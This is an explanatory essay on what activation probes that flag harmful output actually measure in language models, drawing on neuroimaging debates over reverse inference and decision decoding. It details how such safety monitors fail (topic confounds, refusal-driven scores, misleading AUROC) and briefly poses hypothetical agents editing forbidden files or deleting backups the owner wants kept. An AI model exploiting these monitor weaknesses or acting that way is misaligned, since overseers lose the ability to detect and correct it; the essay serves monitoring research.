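# What a probe that predicts harmful output reads from a language model's activations

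## What is an activation probe, and what might its score mean?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. With a language model, the label might be the language of a text, whether a sentence is true, or whether the model is likely to produce something harmful. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to neuroscience studies from the early 2000s that trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity. Several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016. Among them, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier at each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points; a probe, too, measures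 the network without changing it.

Safety researchers took up probes largely because they require so little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation a second language model would use to read the conversation. A probe can also produce a score before the model starts responding.

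It is hard to say what a probe's score measures. The score gets its meaning only from the training labels, and quite different facts about a prompt, or about the model, can fit the same labels.

### From a prompt to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, so that the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts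 the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of two models probed in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026), has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector. A 20-token prompt therefore produces about two million numbers, and a simple probe uses 3,584 of them.

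The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the activation at "kill" contains nothing about Python, so a probe applied there bases its score only on "How do I kill", which sounds alarming without the rest of the sentence. Only activations from the last token of the request onward can depend on the whole request.

In chat models, the software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's words to mark where the reply begins. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares probes at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token. The model produces the first token of its reply from the final layer at the last template token, so whatever determines that first token must be present there. A probe at that position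 can therefore pick up the coming reply as well as the request. Across 15 models, Mishra and colleagues found that scores taken there followed each model's own decision to refuse. Balani and Panda, who also read the last token of a templated prompt, therefore seem too confident when they describe their probe as reading the model's computation about the input, not its upcoming answer.

### Fitting the probe

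Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts, half of them labelled harmful. The researcher runs each one through the model, records the activation h at a chosen layer and token, and looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score

z = w·h + b

high for the harmful prompts and low for the others. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The logistic function then turns the score into an estimated probability:

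p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half. For example, if the activation is h = (2, −1), the weights are w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. A real probe does the same sum with thousands of terms. Logistic regression finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. A cruder method, which often works nearly as well, subtracts the average benign activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as the direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026) used this method with 100 examples of each kind in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*.

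Researchers choose the layer mostly by trial and error. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the training data, scoring it on the rest, and repeating with a different part held out each time. Balani and Panda found that the best layer depended on the benign examples, and was layer 13 when these were ordinary instructions and layer 23 when they resembled harmful requests. They take this as a sign that a real distinction in meaning needs more computation than a surface cue.

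The researcher must also choose whether to read a single token or pool the whole text by taking an average, a maximum or a learned weighting. On the conversations McKenzie and colleagues tested, last-token probes did poorly and learned weighting did best.

Labels matter more than either choice, since they fix what the probe learns to predict:

- McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much was at stake in a conversation, so their label describes the text.
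- Llorente-Saguer took the label from the dataset a prompt came from.
- *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fits probes to the tokens of harmful and benign completions, the text that stands in the place of a reply.
- Sarfati, in *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, compared the files on disk before and after each command that a coding agent ran, so the label records what the command changed.

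A probe must be tested on examples it was not fitted on, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually match even random labels perfectly. Balani and Panda had 450 prompts for a probe with 3,584 weights. Llorente-Saguer fitted on one set of prompts, chose the layer with another, and tested on a third that included three datasets absent from the fitting. Testing on new examples does not help if all the data share the same flaw. The harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, all end in a full stop, and the benign instructions in Alpaca mostly do not. A classifier that used only the last character would separate the two almost perfectly, even on unseen prompts from the same sources, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation.

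The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Medical researchers also use AUROC for diagnostic tests, and *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil (1982) with showing that it equals an older statistic computed from ranks.

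AUROC measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones, but an operator also needs to know how many cases the probe catches at a chosen threshold. Two of Llorente-Saguer's fitting methods had similar average AUROCs, 0.975 and 0.982, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of benign prompts, the first caught 71% of harmful prompts and the second 80%. The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at the same false-alarm rate.

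### Four things the score could be reading

Suppose a probe for harmful output has done well in testing and now gives a new prompt a high score. If we conclude that a particular process is under way inside the model because a signal associated with it has appeared, we are making what neuroscientists call a reverse inference. At least four things could have produced the signal.

The probe may respond to topic, such as mentions of poisons or malware, or the wording typical of texts about them. It may respond to a harm judgement, meaning the model's internal classification of the request as harmful, regardless of what the model then does. It may track the model's disposition to comply, which is how often the model would carry out the request if someone sampled many replies from the same state. Or it may track intent, meaning the model's own settled plan to bring something about. Intent does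 not require a harmful request, since an agent can form a bad plan during an innocent task.

In most datasets these occur together, so a good test result doesn't show which one the probe's score reflects. Each case below separates two of them.

| Case | High score if the probe reads | Low score if it reads |
|---|---|---|
| A toxicologist asks what dose of paracetamol damages the liver and how long the antidote still works | topic | harm judgement |
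| A user asks for a friendly text that will get a grandmother to read out the code her bank just sent, and the model tends to write it | disposition to comply | topic |
| A user asks for working ransomware and the model refuses | harm judgement | disposition to comply |
| An agent under orders not to edit existing files tries to edit one, runs its script in the wrong folder and changes nothing | intent | topic |
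| A user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent settles on deleting backups that the owner wants to keep | intent | harm judgement |
| A model answers a borderline request in seven samples out of ten, and the probe reads it before any plan has settled | disposition to comply | intent |

On one independent set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful.

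The ransomware case is more awkward for anyone who wants to predict output, because the score is high and no harmful output follows. Mishra and colleagues write a harm score as a mixture,

s = a·J + b·P + ε

where J is the model's judgement of the request, P rises with the model's tendency to refuse, a and b are the weights of the two, and ε is noise. Harmful requests usually raise both J and P. If b is large, the score goes up because the model is about to refuse, and goes down when a clever framing talks the model out of refusing, which is when an operator most needs the warning. A probe trained on harmful *prompts* can easily end up like this, whereas one that predicted harmful *answers* ought to fall as refusal becomes more likely. Nobody can recover a and b by looking at the score alone, since the model forms its plan from the same request that it judges.

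Sarfati's experiment included a case close to the failed edit. A coding agent trying to repair a bug wrote a script to change the relevant files, but a stray command had moved the agent to another directory. The script crashed and no file changed, so the command was labelled benign, because the labels came from comparing files on disk. One turn later the agent ran essentially the same script without the stray command, and this time the label was "overwrite", although the plan was the same. Most of the probe's few false alarms were edits that the agent attempted and failed to make, so when the plan and the outcome differ, its score tends to match the plan. These edits were allowed, though. The agent never changed an existing file in the episodes where the instructions forbade it, so the case separates a plan from its outcome but doesn't show what a forbidden plan would look like.

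### The user's intent and the model's

Papers on "harmful intent", a phrase Llorente-Saguer uses in a title, usually mean the intent of the person who wrote the prompt. The labels in that paper separate prompts drawn from collections of harmful requests from ordinary or harmless prompts, and don't refer to any plan of the model's. The paper also tested detection in "abliterated" models, whose weights were edited to remove refusal, and the AUROC was within 0.003 of that for the unedited chat models. Since removing refusal barely changed the accuracy of detection, the score is little help in predicting what the edited model will do.

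A probe cannot detect the user's intent either. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) treats the harmfulness of a request as depending on its text, the user's aim and the context, such as whether the user has authorisation. If an incident responder and a criminal type the same question about malware into the same model, the model computes the same activations for both, so every probe gives both the same score. Schwarz therefore labels the request as expressed and makes no claim about the person behind it. A label on a single prompt cannot support more than that, and "harmful intent" in this literature is generally best read as "text that asks for something harmful".

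### A probe that knows only the topic

An example with 1,000 prompts illustrates how well a probe could predict harmful output from topic alone. Half the prompts concern a harmful topic, and the model gives a harmful answer to 300 of these and refuses the other 200. The remaining 500 prompts are benign and get no harmful answers, so there are 300 positives and 700 negatives. The probe detects topic perfectly and nothing else, scoring every harmful-topic prompt 1 and every benign prompt 0.

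Compare a random positive with a random negative. In 500 cases out of 700 the negative is a benign prompt, and the positive wins. In the other 200 it is a refused prompt on a harmful topic, the two scores tie, and the tie counts half. So

AUROC = (500 + 0.5 × 200) / 700 = 0.857.

Within the harmful-topic prompts, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe's scores can't be used to predict which of these prompts the model will answer, even though its overall AUROC is respectable.

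That figure also depends on how many easy prompts the researcher includes. With 5,000 benign prompts instead of 500, the same probe scores (5,000 + 100) / 5,200 = 0.981. The probe's weakness is clearer when false alarms are limited to 1% of the negatives, which is 7 prompts in the original set. If chance breaks the ties, the probe can flag only 3.5% of the harmful-topic prompts before it reaches that limit, so it catches 3.5% of the harmful answers.

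A probe that reads harm judgement could do even worse. Suppose the model rates all 200 refused prompts as more harmful than the 300 it answers, which is plausible because models tend to refuse what they rate as most harmful. Within the harmful-topic group, the probe then ranks every pair in the wrong order and has an AUROC of 0. Its AUROC over all 1,000 prompts is still 500/700, or 0.714, and a reader who saw only that number would think the probe worked modestly well.

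Real probes show a milder version of the same drop, at least when the task is to recognise harmful requests. Schwarz fitted probes on five models using harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and they reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test. The AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs, in which both requests share a topic but one asks for harm and the other for legitimate work. A classifier that used only word counts fell from 0.976 to 0.535 on the same change, close to the 0.5 that a pure topic detector would score. The activations therefore contained some information about the requested action that the word counts did not.

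One remedy is to compute AUROC within groups that share a topic or task and then average the results. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) does this for agents that sometimes act without authorisation. Violations clustered in certain task templates, so a probe could have raised its pooled AUROC by recognising the template. On the 1,000 prompts, the topic probe scores 0.5 by this measure, because the benign group contains no harmful answers to rank and drops out of the average.

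## What does activity in a brain region show about a mental process?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the brain while a person performs a task. Blood oxygen rises where neurons are more active, so a scan gives a coarse picture of which regions respond. Neuroscientists first used fMRI to find the regions that respond to a known mental process. Many soon also made reverse inferences, in which they saw activity in a region and inferred which mental process had caused it.

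The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, responds reliably when people look at fearful faces. But learning, surprise and attention also activate it, as the primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out. A researcher who knows only that someone's amygdala is active therefore can't conclude that the person is afraid.

### The argument and its Bayesian form

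The psychologist Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, wrote out the reasoning he kept meeting in the discussion sections of fMRI papers. It goes roughly like this:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were using mental process X.
3. So the people doing task A were using process X.

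In one of Poldrack's examples, people played an economic game in which they could punish players who had cheated. Punishing activated the dorsal striatum, a region that other studies had linked to reward, and the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another group scanned rats, saw more activity in the striatum during suckling than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack thought nearly every imaging paper, including his own, made some inferences of this kind.

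The argument is deductively invalid, because both premises can be true when something other than X has activated Z. Logicians call the mistake affirming the consequent. (Rain makes the grass wet, and the grass is wet, but somebody may have left the sprinkler on.) It would be valid if Z were active when X occurred and at no other time. Invalid arguments can still supply evidence, though, and Poldrack went on to ask how much this one supplies. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

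P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) · P(X) / [P(Z | X) · P(X) + P(Z | not X) · P(not X)]

P(X | Z) is the probability that the process is under way, given that the region is active. P(X) is the prior, the probability one would have given to the process before seeing the scan, knowing which task the person was doing. The formula is easier to use with odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p):

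odds after the scan = Bayes factor × odds before it

Bayes factor = P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The Bayes factor measures selectivity, or how much more often the signal occurs with the process than without it. A region can respond almost every time the process occurs without being selective. Suppose difficult memory tasks activate part of the prefrontal cortex 80% of the time, and so do tasks involving pain, emotion and everything else. The Bayes factor is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so activity in the region is no evidence that a person is doing a difficult memory task. This is a version of an example by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, whom *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022) quotes at length.

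### Broca's area

Poldrack tried the formula on one of the best-known links between a brain region and a function. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is thought to support language. He searched for activity in a 20 mm wide cube in that area using BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
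| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of 2.3. If someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language, seeing the region active should raise that to 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

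An even prior is too high for this database, because only 27% of its comparisons concerned language. Using 27% as the prior gives a probability of 166/365, or 45%, so most of the comparisons that activated this "language area" were about something else. Inactivity is even weaker evidence. The same counts give it a Bayes factor of 0.88, which barely lowers the odds that a comparison concerned language.

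The result depends on the size of the region examined. At the same spot, the Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. The region researchers commonly call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube. The result also depends on how narrowly the mental process is defined. BrainMap used labels as broad as "language" and "attention", while psychologists want to infer particular processes. Poldrack considered this the most important limitation of his analysis.

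A researcher can't make a region more selective, but can raise the prior probability that a process is involved by choosing a task that probably requires it, or by adding evidence from behaviour. Poldrack's example was a study in which Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas engage emotion more than others. People also took longer to approve of harming someone in a direct, personal way, which suggested an emotional conflict. Poldrack thought the two findings together made a stronger case. The imaging evidence is still disputed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) argues, following the philosopher Colin Klein, that the regions involved serve too many processes for their activity to test the theory properly.

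Like a brain scan, behaviour alone does not show which mental process is involved. People respond more slowly when they have more to remember, but also when the letters on the screen are small. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) note in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* that no psychologist would attribute the second delay to memory.

### Comparing theories instead

In the same journal issue as Poldrack's article, Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, described an inference that needs no selective region. Find two conditions that involve different processes according to one theory and the same processes according to another. If the patterns of brain activity differ in kind, that favours the first theory, wherever in the brain the differences fall. (Other authors use "forward inference" more loosely, for any prediction of brain activity from a known process.)

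Henson's example concerned recognition memory. People sometimes remember seeing a word, and sometimes just know that they have seen it. One theory holds that these judgements differ only in memory strength, which is greater for "remember". Another holds that they draw on two kinds of memory. Henson and colleagues found that a region at the back of the brain was more active for "remember" than for "know", while one in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know". Both regions were more active for either judgement than for new words. A difference in memory strength alone should not raise activity in one region and lower it in the other, so the result seemed to favour two kinds of memory.

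The only assumption about the brain is that a single process stays in the same region across the experiment's conditions. But the result favors a theory only over the alternatives the researcher considered, as Henson's next experiment showed. He suspected that people who merely "know" a word spend longer checking their answer. When he asked people how confident they were, the frontal region was most active for unsure answers, whether the word was old or new. One kind of memory plus a checking process would explain that just as well.

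Schwarz's matched pairs of prompts work in a similar way, since probes that detected only the topic would have done no better than chance on them. But a single probe cannot meet Henson's full standard, because it gives one number, and a higher number might just mean more of the same thing, such as blunter wording.

### Replies to Poldrack

Poldrack's formula needs a prior, and in most studies nobody knows what it should be. In 2014 the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed leaving it out. On his view, as Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise it, a scan can only favour one hypothesis over another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so, and is the probability of the activity under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The scan can then count as evidence even if people disagree about the prior.

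This repairs the argument by narrowing its conclusion. A likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of pain over memory doesn't establish that pain is probable, and it has no bearing on a third process that nobody included in the comparison. Philosophers call this problem the "best of a bad lot". The operator of a monitor still needs the prior, because deciding whether to block a reply requires knowing how probable harm is.

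Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, kept the Bayesian form but proposed calculating every probability within a single task. A region that responds to dozens of mental processes across tasks may respond to only one of them during reading. Its activity during reading is then good evidence for that process.

In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), Poldrack accepted Hutzler's analysis. He had never thought reverse inference worthless, and he disliked seeing reviewers refer to a "reverse inference fallacy". He and Anthony Wagner had used it themselves for well-studied parts of the prefrontal cortex in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004). Hutzler's method works when earlier studies have covered very similar tasks, but Poldrack objected that researchers mostly use reverse inference when a region is unexpectedly active during a task that has no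 such studies.

Poldrack preferred to measure selectivity on a large scale. A researcher trains a classifier on activity patterns from the whole brain, rather than checking whether one region is active, and tests it on people whose data were not used in training. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and a decoder is the same kind of tool as a probe. In work that Poldrack and Yarkoni review, one decoder was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of eight tasks a person was doing. Another was over 50% accurate at choosing among 26 experimental contrasts, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

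Yarkoni and colleagues tried to get closer to mental processes, as distinct from tasks, with a program called Neurosynth. It collects the terms and brain coordinates in thousands of published papers and estimates how strongly activity at each point predicts a term such as "pain". In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is active during many kinds of task, is selective for pain. Yarkoni objected that they had relied mainly on comparing pain with three other groups of terms, and that the statistics they compared reflect the amount of evidence rather than the size of the effect.

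Neurosynth also gives every term a prior of 0.5, although pain appears in about 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%. With that prior, a reported probability of 80% means a Bayes factor of 4. If the priors were the terms' actual frequencies, the same factor would give probabilities of 13% for pain and 43% for memory. Yarkoni did not trust those frequencies either, because they reflect what scientists choose to study, not how often people are in pain. He concluded that we can infer almost nothing from activity in the region about whether a person is in pain.

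Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic. They think much of the criticism applies only to using a reverse inference to accept a hypothesis, not to using it to choose which hypotheses to test next. That seems right, and it makes a probe's alarm easier to defend as a reason to examine a conversation than as a conclusion about it.

Later decoders have closed part of the gap between tasks and processes. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) combined 30 studies with 837 participants and 196 experimental conditions. It held out three whole studies at a time, a much harder test than holding out people, and its decoder could still recognise the components of tasks it had not been trained on. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) had found little evidence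 that earlier decoders would work with new laboratories or experimental designs. However, the components decoded in the 2018 paper were mostly simple, such as faces, digits, calculation or moving the left hand, so the result does not establish that an intention could be decoded in this way.

They also point out that a classifier trained to detect right-hand movements will typically label left-hand movements as right-hand ones if most of its negative examples come from tasks that don't involve the hands. Nothing in its training made it tell the two apart. For the same reason, a probe trained on harmful requests and ordinary instructions is likely to label an innocent question about poison as harmful.

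### Information that the system may not use

Even a decoder that is accurate, selective and tested on new people could mislead us about the brain. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) rejects what it calls the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if a classifier can extract information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information.

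A representation here means a state that carries information and has a role in the system because of that information. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), activity in one brain region represents something if it conveys information about that thing to other regions, which use the information to produce successful behaviour. A scientist's classifier is outside the brain, and it will use any difference between two conditions that helps separate them, whether or not the brain uses that difference.

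The best evidence for their view comes from the primary visual cortex, which neuroscientists understand unusually well. Neurons there form columns that respond to edges of a particular orientation. Classifiers can tell from fMRI scans of this area which way a striped pattern tilts, even though a voxel, the smallest unit of an fMRI image, is too coarse to distinguish the columns. Researchers have offered several explanations for why the decoding works. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns of one orientation than another. Or the classifier may be using a large-scale bias in how the area maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. The area does represent orientation, as the dictum predicts, but nobody is sure that the classifier gets its answer from that representation.

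Classifiers decode the direction of movement better from the primary visual cortex than from MT+, even though most cells in MT+ respond to direction and fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. A researcher who ranked the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly conclude that the primary visual cortex is more specialized for motion.

Accurate decoding also doesn't show what format a system uses to store information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the system stored numbers in binary and the researchers decoded them using features of their decimal form. This worked because each binary number corresponds to exactly one decimal number. Similarly, a probe can match a researcher's category of "harmful intent" even if the model doesn't use that category.

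Decoders can still be useful. Ritchie and colleagues compare them with brain–machine interfaces, in which a decoder moves a cursor or an artificial limb. An engineer can build one using any signal that works, without claiming to have discovered how the brain plans a movement.

Ivanova and colleagues applied the objection to artificial networks. One of their concerns is what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". The retina passes on the information from which the brain recognises a face, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could find faces in retinal activity, though the retina does not recognise anything. More generally, no stage of processing can add information about the input that earlier stages lacked. A powerful enough probe on a language model's earliest layer, given the vectors for every token, could compute whether a request was harmful, and its success would then reflect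 the probe's computation rather than the model's.

Researchers usually respond by keeping the probe simple, most often linear, so that it can find only information that is already explicit. This helps with the retina problem, but the visual cortex results also come from linear classifiers, so a simple probe doesn't guarantee that the system uses what the probe finds. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs, which suggests that a probe can decode something irrelevant to the model's task. A linear probe also doesn't closely imitate the later layers of a language model, because most of what those layers compute is nonlinear.

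An alternative is to reverse the prediction and use an encoder to predict the activations from a set of features. Two features may be equally easy to decode even though one explains far more of the variation in the activations. If topic labels explained most of the variation and intent labels added almost nothing, that would be a reason for caution about calling the probe an intent detector. Whether the model *uses* a feature is a causal question, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about effects need interventions on the model, because observation can establish only associations.

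### A probe for intent

Suppose someone offers a probe that detects harmful intent on the model's part. It fires in 90% of cases with intent. It also fires in 90% of cases where the topic is sensitive but the model plans nothing harmful, and in 1% of everything else. Assume for simplicity that every case of intent involves a sensitive topic. In a million cases, this would happen:

| Kind of case | Share | Cases | Probe fires in | Alarms |
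|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Sensitive but innocent | 5% | 50,000 | 90% | 45,000 |
| Everything else | 94.9% | 949,000 | 1% | 9,490 |

The probe raises 55,390 alarms, of which 900 are correct, so the probability of intent after an alarm is about 1.6%. This probability is low even though the probe fires in 90% of cases with intent and 5.45% of cases without it. Those rates give a Bayes factor of about 16.5, well into the range conventionally considered strong evidence. The probe's AUROC would be 0.92.

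Within the 51,000 cases on sensitive topics, intent is present in 1,000, or 1.96%. After an alarm, it is present in 900 of 45,900, also 1.96%. The Bayes factor is 1, so once we know the topic is sensitive, an alarm provides no further evidence of intent. All of the probe's apparent success at detecting intent comes from detecting sensitive topics. A perfect topic filter would serve an operator better, since it would flag 51,000 cases instead of 55,390 and catch all 1,000 cases of intent.

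The low posterior and the Bayes factor of 1 are separate problems, and fixing one would not by itself fix the other. An improved probe might fire in 60% of cases with intent and 6% of sensitive but innocent ones. Its Bayes factor within sensitive topics would then be 10, so it would distinguish intent from topic. But the odds of intent on those topics start at 1 to 50, so an alarm would raise them only to 1 to 5, and five in six alarms on sensitive topics would still be false.

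The overall Bayes factor also depends on the mixture of cases without intent, not only on the probe. If sensitive but innocent cases made up 0.5% of the traffic instead of 5%, with ordinary cases making up the difference, the original probe would have a Bayes factor of about 62. If they made up half the traffic, it would be about 2. Poldrack's Bayes factor of 2.3 for Broca's area likewise depends on which experiments people had put into BrainMap.

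Under Machery's approach, we would have to name the rival hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for intent is 0.9/0.01 = 90 against an ordinary conversation and 1 against innocent interest in a sensitive topic. A developer could truthfully report either number. Under Hutzler's approach, we would calculate all the probabilities within one kind of conversation. This answers Poldrack's objection about unfamiliar tasks better for a monitor than it did in neuroscience, because an operator can often tell what a conversation is about and collect data on that topic in advance.

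### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

An fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons, and it measures blood flow, which lags behind that activity by seconds. But a researcher can record every activation in a language model exactly, so explanations of decoding that rely on the coarseness of voxels do not apply to language models.

The bigger difference is in the experiments researchers can run. Poldrack had to estimate selectivity from comparisons other laboratories had published. Researchers with a probe can write a thousand harmless questions about poisons, run them all in an afternoon and count how often the probe flags them. They can change a single word of a prompt, or sample a hundred replies from the same starting point, without fatigue or learning from earlier trials affecting the results. They can also alter the activations directly, more precisely than anyone can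 alter a brain, as Ivanova and colleagues note. The practical limits that kept neuroscientists from knowing how selective their signals were therefore mostly don't apply to probes.

Recording activations exactly doesn't protect against flawed data, however. The harmful prompts in AdvBench end in full stops, and the activations reflect that punctuation as well as the prompts' content.

Labels for a mental process may be harder to get for a model than for a person. A psychologist who wants to study memory can ask people to hold a list of words in mind, and most of them will do it. Even then, the task seldom isolates the process. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that asking people to press a button when a picture appears also changes how they attend to the pictures. They found more than 1,800 papers that mention a "working memory task" in the title or abstract, but that name doesn't establish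 which process the task measures. It is unclear what the equivalent task for intent would be. Telling a model to plan something harmful produces examples of the model following that instruction, which may not resemble a plan it forms by itself. The innocent rows of the table are easy to fill in by experiment, but the first row requires cases of intent identified by some means other than the probe.

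## Does predicting a choice early show that it has already been made?

Research on voluntary movement avoids part of this labelling problem because the movement itself is the label. A person chooses when to press a button, or which of two to press, and researchers examine the preceding brain activity. They have repeatedly found activity that predicts the movement before the person reports having decided on it, and some have concluded that the brain had already made the choice. One could draw the same conclusion from a probe that predicts a harmful answer before the model has written a word, and most of the same objections apply.

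### Libet's clock

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that comes before movements people make of their own accord. It is a few microvolts in size, and researchers find it by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them.

Benjamin Libet later compared the timing of the readiness potential with people's own reports. His participants watched a fast clock, moved a wrist whenever they felt like it, and then reported where the clock had been when they first felt the urge. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) puts the start of the potential about 550 milliseconds before an unplanned movement, and the reported urge about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought a person could still veto the movement in those last 200 milliseconds, but many readers concluded that conscious decisions come too late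 to cause anything.

The potential may have little to do with deciding. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) points out that similar potentials occur before people decide not to move, and before a cue has told them which hand to use. Asking people to pay attention to their decisions, as Libet did, also makes the potential start earlier. A better marker is the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain when people choose which hand to move. Haggard and Eimer found that this difference began about 800 milliseconds before the movement, while people reported their choice about 350 milliseconds before it, so the brain activity still came first, but by less than half a second.

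### Left or right, seven seconds early

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported a much longer gap between predictive brain activity and the reported decision. Participants lay in an fMRI scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either their left or right index finger, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. By these reports, they made 89% of their decisions within the last second before the press. But a decoder trained on local patterns of brain activity predicted which button they would press seven seconds before the reported decision, with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this using activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, or in a region further back. Because blood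 flow lags behind neural activity, the true lead may have been ten seconds.

In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a 7-tesla scanner at one-millimetre resolution, scanning only the frontopolar cortex. Twelve students took part, but the researchers excluded one who had waited unusually long between presses and favoured one button. The others made about 11 choices in each of ten five-minute runs, on average 30 seconds apart.

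The researchers estimated one activity pattern for left presses and one for right in each run, at each 1.5-second step around the decision. They trained a linear support vector machine on nine runs and tested it on the tenth, using small spheres of voxels throughout the region. This type of classifier draws the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. Accuracy first rose above chance about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision and peaked at 57% just before it.

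The 57% accuracy comes from the best of many locations. If the classifier was equally accurate for both buttons, this corresponds to a Bayes factor of 0.57/0.43, or 1.3, which is lower than the 2.3 Poldrack found for Broca's area. Each test pattern summarised all the left presses or all the right presses in a run, typically five or six, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could predict an individual press.

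Soon and colleagues wrote that these regions "begin to shape" a decision, which is weaker than saying they make it. Medical Xpress (2008) quoted John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on both studies, as saying that nobody yet knew where the brain makes the final decision, or whether it could still reverse a decision that these regions had prepared.

### Predicting a press from the one before

People who try to be spontaneous tend to avoid pressing the same button many times in a row, so an observer could predict their presses without a scanner. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, gave Soon's task to 20 students outside the scanner and trained the same kind of classifier to predict each press from the previous one. Soon and colleagues had kept only participants who used the two buttons about equally. For the 12 students who met that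 standard, the classifier was right 61.6% of the time, about as often as the brain decoders.

The result is shaky. Accuracy for those 12 students ranged from 27% to 82%. Across 19 of the 20 students, excluding one who had pressed left 31 times out of 32, the average was 55.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

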